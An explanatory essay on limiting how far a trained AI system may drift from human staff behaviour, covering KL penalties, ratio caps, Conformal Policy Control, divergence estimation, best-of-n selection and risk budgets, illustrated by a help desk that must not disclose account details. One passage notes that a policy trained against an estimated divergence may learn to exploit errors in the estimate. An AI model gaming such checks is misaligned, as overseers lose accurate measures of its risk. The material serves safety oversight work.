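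For a given β, the optimal policy in KL-regularized reinforcement learning depends only on the reference policy and the reward, not on where training started. A second stage with a new reward and the same reference would therefore keep nothing from the first stage if it ran to its optimum. To keep the earlier gains, the developers have to include the first reward in the second stage's objective. The combined reward has a range of at most R1 + R2, so the ratio cap is at most exp((R1 + R2)/β). This is the same cap as for two stages with that β where the second uses the first's output as its reference.

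The penalty requires an extra model in memory and an extra scoring pass for every output. It probably also reduces ordinary quality somewhat, since resetting the reference often improved scores. It does little to keep rare outcomes rare, and it no longer applies after training, when outputs are selected at inference.

A stricter form of anchoring limits the ratio itself. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy with acceptable risk and lets developers optimize it however they like. Before each round's policy is used, the method lowers the probability of any action that is now more than a set number of times as likely as under the original safe policy, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The system can do this by sampling from the optimized policy and rejecting some of the actions above that threshold, with higher ratios rejected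 more often.

Rescaling raises the true cap from the threshold to the threshold divided by the share of draws that the system accepts. The help desk's 3-nat training stage has no ratio cap if the scores are normally distributed, with no maximum. With a threshold of 82, the system would accept 82% of its draws, and the true cap would be 82/0.82 = 100. Getting a finite cap would therefore take only about 1.2 draws per answer on average. But a cap of 100 would use up the manager's whole budget, and best-of-5 afterwards would raise it to 500.

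Prinster and colleagues choose the threshold based on a stated tolerance for risk. They start with actions from the safe policy, each labelled by whether it broke a rule, and reweight them to estimate how often the clipped policy would break that rule. Starting from the safest threshold, they raise it until the estimate exceeds the tolerance. The estimate also counts the next action as if it were certain to break the rule and carried the largest possible weight. With a ratio cap of 100 and a tolerance of one in 10,000, this allowance alone requires about a million calibration examples.

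Their experiments used far looser tolerances. In one, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem modelled on protein design. The safe policy came from the history of a search algorithm, not from people. Without control, the share of invalid sequences rose above 80%. Runs with a tolerance above 60% finished with slightly better results than the uncontrolled run, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations on invalid sequences.

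The guarantee has an error term that depends on how much the threshold would move if one calibration example were replaced. It also holds only on average over contexts, and only while the mix of contexts stays the same. Suppose the staff's one-in-a-million disclosures all happen in one type of request that makes up a thousandth of the traffic. The staff then disclose details in one in 1,000 requests of that type, so a cap of 100 allows the system to disclose them in up to 10%. If that type of request becomes more common, the overall disclosure rate rises.

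### Measuring the finished system

The developers can also skip the individual stages and compare the final trained model directly with the clone, the model trained on the unfiltered demonstrations. In the sum of log ratios, the intermediate probabilities cancel, leaving only the final model's probability and the clone's. Scoring the same outputs with both models therefore captures the effect of every training stage and data filter, including unrecorded ones. The developers still have to count selection at inference separately, because it doesn't change the model's probabilities.

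Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating the density ratio from samples when developers can't calculate a system's output probabilities. One way is to train a classifier to tell staff answers from system answers, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an answer a 90% chance of having come from the system, the estimated ratio is 9. The method compares the system with the staff's real answers, so it doesn't rely on a clone. But it can't reliably estimate a ratio for behaviour that neither sample contains.

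Nobody can calculate the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because the sum runs over every possible text. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) tested several estimates on GPT-2 models that continued film reviews. The reference model was trained on ordinary reviews, and further training had made the other model more likely to write positive ones. Over 512 prompts, the true divergence averaged about 6.76 nats.

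Averaging log ratios over sampled texts gave the right answer, with a standard deviation of 0.16 nats when the researchers used one text per prompt. A widely used alternative adds a correction to each log ratio so that no result is negative. The correction averages to zero in theory, but it becomes enormous when the sample includes a text, here often a negative review, to which the reference model assigns a much higher probability than the new model does. The corrected estimate was 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54, so developers who relied on it could have underestimated how far the new model had moved from the reference model.

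Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by calculating part of the average exactly. A text's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. At each position in a sampled text, their method compares the two models' full distributions over the next token, instead of using only the sampled token. The standard deviation fell to 0.11 nats, and the estimate can't be negative. The models compute those distributions anyway, so the amount of computation is of the same order.

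Their method also helps with some rare outcomes. If the outcome that rose from one in a billion to 1% starts with a token that no other outcome starts with, and the whole rise happens at that token, the 0.15 nats show up in every sampled text. If the rise is spread over many tokens, most of it doesn't show up until a sample takes that path. The method needs next-token probabilities, which best-of-n selection doesn't supply.

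Even with a better estimate, averaging over requests can hide a large divergence on one type of request. If 999 types have a divergence of zero and one has 20 nats, the average is 0.02 nats. Developers should therefore report the largest values by type as well as the mean, although this will still miss any type that nobody samples.

### Response length and other chosen features

KL divergence can also miss changes that any reader would notice. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* compares ways of training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue and summarization, including one that imitates best-of-n. At a similar win rate, some competing methods had nearly doubled the average response length, but the estimated KL divergence did not reflect the difference.

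The paper gives two possible reasons. Policies at the same divergence can behave very differently, and the divergence is hard to estimate from a limited sample. A policy trained with a penalty on the estimated divergence may even learn to exploit errors in the estimate. Best-of-n avoids that risk because n is fixed in advance and requires no estimation, but it requires n draws per answer.

A simple calculation supports the first reason. Suppose a model ends its answer after any given token with probability 2%, so answers average 50 tokens. If training halves that probability and changes nothing else, the average length doubles to 100 tokens, but the KL divergence is only 0.31 nats. Even a perfect estimate would be small compared with the 3 nats the help desk allows for training. The paper's results don't show how much of the discrepancy came from this and how much from bad estimates.

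A manager who cares about length, refusals, requests for passwords or promises of refunds should therefore measure them directly. The help desk's manager can understand and act on the rise in empty promises from 5% to 18.5% under best-of-4 much more easily than a divergence in nats. Measuring chosen features also helps when most of the divergence comes from harmless changes in wording, or when the developers have staff answers to compare with but no good model of those answers.

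Such a comparison can prove that a system has moved but can't rule it out. Grouping outputs by a feature never increases the KL divergence, so the divergence in length is a lower bound on the total. A system could match the staff in length, tone and refusal rate and still have learned to give out account numbers. Training the system to match the measured features would make such a gap more likely, because everything else would be free to change.

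### Selection steps that nobody records

Developers often train several models, or save many checkpoints of one, and deploy whichever scores best. The chosen model's probability of any harmful outcome can't exceed the sum of all n candidates' probabilities, which is n times their average. If 20 checkpoints have an average disclosure rate of one in 100,000, the chosen one could have a rate as high as one in 5,000. Choosing among system prompts or sampling settings can have the same effect.

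The extra factor of n isn't always needed. If every checkpoint has a proven ratio cap of 100 relative to the staff, the chosen checkpoint has that cap too. The factor is needed when the developers know only how the training process behaves on average.

Choosing between candidate policies by a safety test also favours those whose risk the test happened to underestimate. Prinster and colleagues describe this problem with the natural approach, which is to estimate each candidate's risk and take the most aggressive one that still looks safe. Suppose 20 checkpoints each cause harm in one of every 1,000 answers on average, and the developers test each on 1,000 answers. Each checkpoint has a 37% chance of showing no harm, and at least one of the 20 will almost certainly have a clean result. That result is no evidence that the checkpoint is safer than the others, so deploying it on that basis gains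 nothing. The developers would need to test it again on new answers.

Users also select when they ask n times and keep the answer they like best, which can make an answer up to n times as likely. They can also combine answers, and a limit on each single answer doesn't cover the combination. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) shows this for a definition of copyright protection that caps density ratios, so that a model's answer to any prompt is at most 2^k times as likely as under a model that never saw the protected work.

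Cohen proves that a model can meet this condition and still let a user recover k bits of its training data with every prompt. If a safe model would answer with ten random bits, any particular ten have a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a cap of 1,024 allows the other model to give the correct ten every time. A user could collect a text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, in 800 prompts. The help desk would have to set its budget for everything one customer can collect, rather than for each reply.

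Caps also multiply when an agent makes many decisions in one task. A cap of 2 on each of 20 steps allows a combined factor of about a million, which could make a one-in-a-million sequence of actions nearly certain. To keep the whole task within a factor of 100, each step could have a cap of only 1.26. A quantilizer with that cap would choose from the top 79% of actions, so it would barely optimize at all. Selecting among complete runs avoids this problem, since best-of-5 has a cap of 5 however many steps a run contains. But the system then has to try all five runs somewhere harmless before it acts.

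A running account can use a limited budget better than equal caps do. A method by He and colleagues for preventing a language model from copying protected text keeps such an account. At each token, the system subtracts what it has used so far from what it has been allotted so far, and can use the difference. Tokens on which the safe and risky models agree use almost none of the budget, which leaves more for tokens on which they differ. Copying tends to start early in a continuation, so the system starts the account below zero if the prompt looks like memorized text.

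This schedule gave a better trade-off between copying and quality than either a fixed limit per token or a single total limit that could be used up at any rate. With a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model paired with a 70-billion-parameter risky one, generation was about 1.1 times slower. At a setting that removed at least three-quarters of the measurable excess copying, 53% of the claims in generated biographies were supported, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. A version that limits the log ratio instead of KL produced more fluent but less accurate text at the same level of protection.

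The budgets in those experiments are much too large for the help desk. He and colleagues allowed between 0.1 and 20 nats per token over 200 tokens, or 20 to 4,000 nats per text. A factor of 100 is 4.6 nats for the whole answer, or 0.023 nats per token. A limit of 20 nats on the log ratio can rule out copying a long passage, but it would allow a disclosure with a one-in-a-million probability to become certain.

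### Spending the budget at one stage or several

The manager could apply the whole factor of 100 at one stage. The table compares the mixed plan with two plans that do this, all three starting from 100,000 demonstrations. It assumes that every stage uses the same score and that clones are exact. The percentile is the average share of staff answers that score lower than the system's answer.

| Plan | KL from the staff, in nats | Average percentile | Demonstrations left for cloning | Draws per answer |
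|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1% filter | 4.61 | 99.5 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.62 | 99.0 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Top-half filter, top-tenth quantilizer, best-of-5 | 3.81 | 99.2 | 50,000 | 5, or about 50 if the quantilizer works by sampling |

The plans reach almost the same score, so the choice depends mostly on practical matters. The strict filter takes the least compute to run, but it leaves so few demonstrations that the clone is likely to make more errors. Best-of-100 lets the clone train on all the data but needs extra compute for every request. The mixed plan is a reasonable compromise on compute if the developers can train a model to imitate the quantilizer, although that training adds its own imitation error.

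Best-of-100 is the easiest plan to audit because an auditor needs to check only one number, and can repeat the selection if the system logs its rejected answers. A filter is just as easy to audit if the developers archive the data they discard. Without that archive, nobody can reconstruct q from the data that remain. The mixed plan needs three accurate records, often from three teams, and an error in any of them makes the total wrong.

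Selection at inference is also the easiest stage to undo. If the manager learns of a disclosure, switching off best-of-5 immediately cuts the limit from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000. To remove the quantilizer, the developers need the model from before that stage. To remove the filter, they need the discarded demonstrations and have to repeat all the training that followed. When the harm rate among humans is uncertain, this is a good reason to keep the early stages mild and put more of the budget at the end, even though this takes more computation per answer.
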